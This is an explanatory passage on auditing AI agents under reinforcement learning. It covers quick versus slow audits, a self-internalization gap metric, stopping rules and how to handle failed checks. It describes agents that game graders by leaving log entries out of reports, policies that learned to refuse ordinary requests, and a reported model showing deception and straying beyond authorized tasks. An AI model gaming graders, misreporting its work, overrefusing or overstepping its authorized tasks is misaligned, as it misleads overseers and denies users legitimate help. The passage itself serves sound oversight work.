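A sudden late improvement is as suspicious as a fall. The policies that learned to refuse ordinary requests improved slowly for at least 700 steps before their gold scores jumped. If the pumping-station agent's score jumps like this, someone should read a sample of its reports before accepting the improvement as real. Reading several together helps, because a missing log entry may look like an accident in one report but not in ten. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI detector of cheating in code whose score on a standard accuracy measure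 rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it compared ten attempts at once, though it remained poor at recognizing subtler cheating.

Quick and slow audits can also come to disagree more often. In a quick audit, someone might read a report for an hour, while in a slow one an engineer diagnoses the fault from scratch. Wan and colleagues found that among graders for robots, cheaper, earlier and more frequent verdicts are generally less informative about whether the robot did its task. The team could take 40 reports that passed a quick audit before training and 40 that passed one after it, then audit all of them slowly. If the slow audits reject two from the first group and eight from the second, the agent may have learned to satisfy quick readers. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 9% of the time, so the team should check more reports before it acts.

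### A warning sign that needs no labels

Mahmoud and colleagues devised a measure called the *self-internalization gap*, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. It compares how the policy writes when it can see the rubric with how it writes when it can't. For each of 300 test questions, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers. They then computed how likely the policy was to write those same answers with and without the rubric:

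gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

A token is a word or part of a word. If the average log-probability per token is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3, so each token is typically about 74% as likely without the rubric as with it. As the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it, the gap moves toward zero.

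In all four main runs, the gap followed the reference panel's scores closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Those correlations partly reflect both measures rising for much of training, so the timing of their peaks is more convincing. The gap was always closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weak judges, this happened in the middle of training, and the gap then leveled off or widened as the panel's scores also stopped improving. The training judge's score kept rising until the end or very near it, so it gave no reason to stop.

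A team can therefore save a copy of the agent every 25 steps, compute the gap for each, and stop training when the gap has not improved for several copies in a row. It can then focus its audits on the copies around the peak. This takes few resources, but Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

The gap also can't show that a rubric is bad. With the strong judges, it kept moving toward zero until the end, even though the panel preferred the untrained model's answers when judging without the rubric. If the invented team's rubric doesn't cover missing log entries, an agent that leaves entries out could still have a gap near zero. The team should use the gap to decide when to audit, but rely on the audits themselves to judge whether the reports are good.

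### After a failed check

The team should decide what counts as a failure before it sees the results, because it is easier to excuse a bad result once the agent is finished and a client is waiting. It might stop training if at least 15 of 100 passing reports are wrong. As in the plan, this rule would catch a hacked share of 20% about 92% of the time, but it would also wrongly stop an agent with a share of 10% about 7% of the time. Over three checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 20%. A narrow failure therefore justifies another batch of audits, as long as the team counts both batches together instead of keeping only the better result.

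If the failure is real, the team can return to the last copy of the agent that passed. This limits the damage, but training that copy further with the same reward will probably produce the same problem. Repeating the run until some version passes is no better, because each failure makes a later pass less convincing. The team needs to change something, such as the grader, the training tasks or the length of the run.

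The training staff need to know what went wrong to fix the right thing, but telling them makes later audits less informative. Suppose 18 of 100 reports fail, 14 of them because of missing log entries. If the staff hear only that the agent failed, the audits stay informative, but the staff have to guess what to fix. If they hear about the log entries, they can repair the grader, but later audits are then weaker evidence about that flaw because the staff have worked specifically to remove it. The audits remain useful for flaws that nobody mentioned. A sensible compromise is to describe the type of error and keep the individual reports secret.

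Training on the 18 failed reports reduces the audit's independence much more, because these auditors' verdicts would then be part of the reward. It can still be the right choice if the flaw is serious and the team has another independent way to test the result, such as comparing it with the findings of the engineers who diagnose each fault before reading the report.

OpenAI recently held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of test results. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026 that the company had shelved the model's planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If OpenAI trained that model on the failures it had found in GPT-6.1, good results on the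 same tests would be weaker evidence of alignment than they would be for a model without such training.

Developers can reduce this problem by not relying on one fixed set of tests. AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs AI agents that search for misbehavior. These methods can find problems that no fixed test covers, but developers have to keep the findings out of the reward too.

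The timing of a failure also matters. If the first batch fails, the invented team still has 200 held-back audits to test a repair, but if the last batch fails, it has none. In that case, the team shouldn't release a repaired agent just because the repair seems sensible. It can release the last version that passed or spend another $20,000 on 100 new audits to test the repair.
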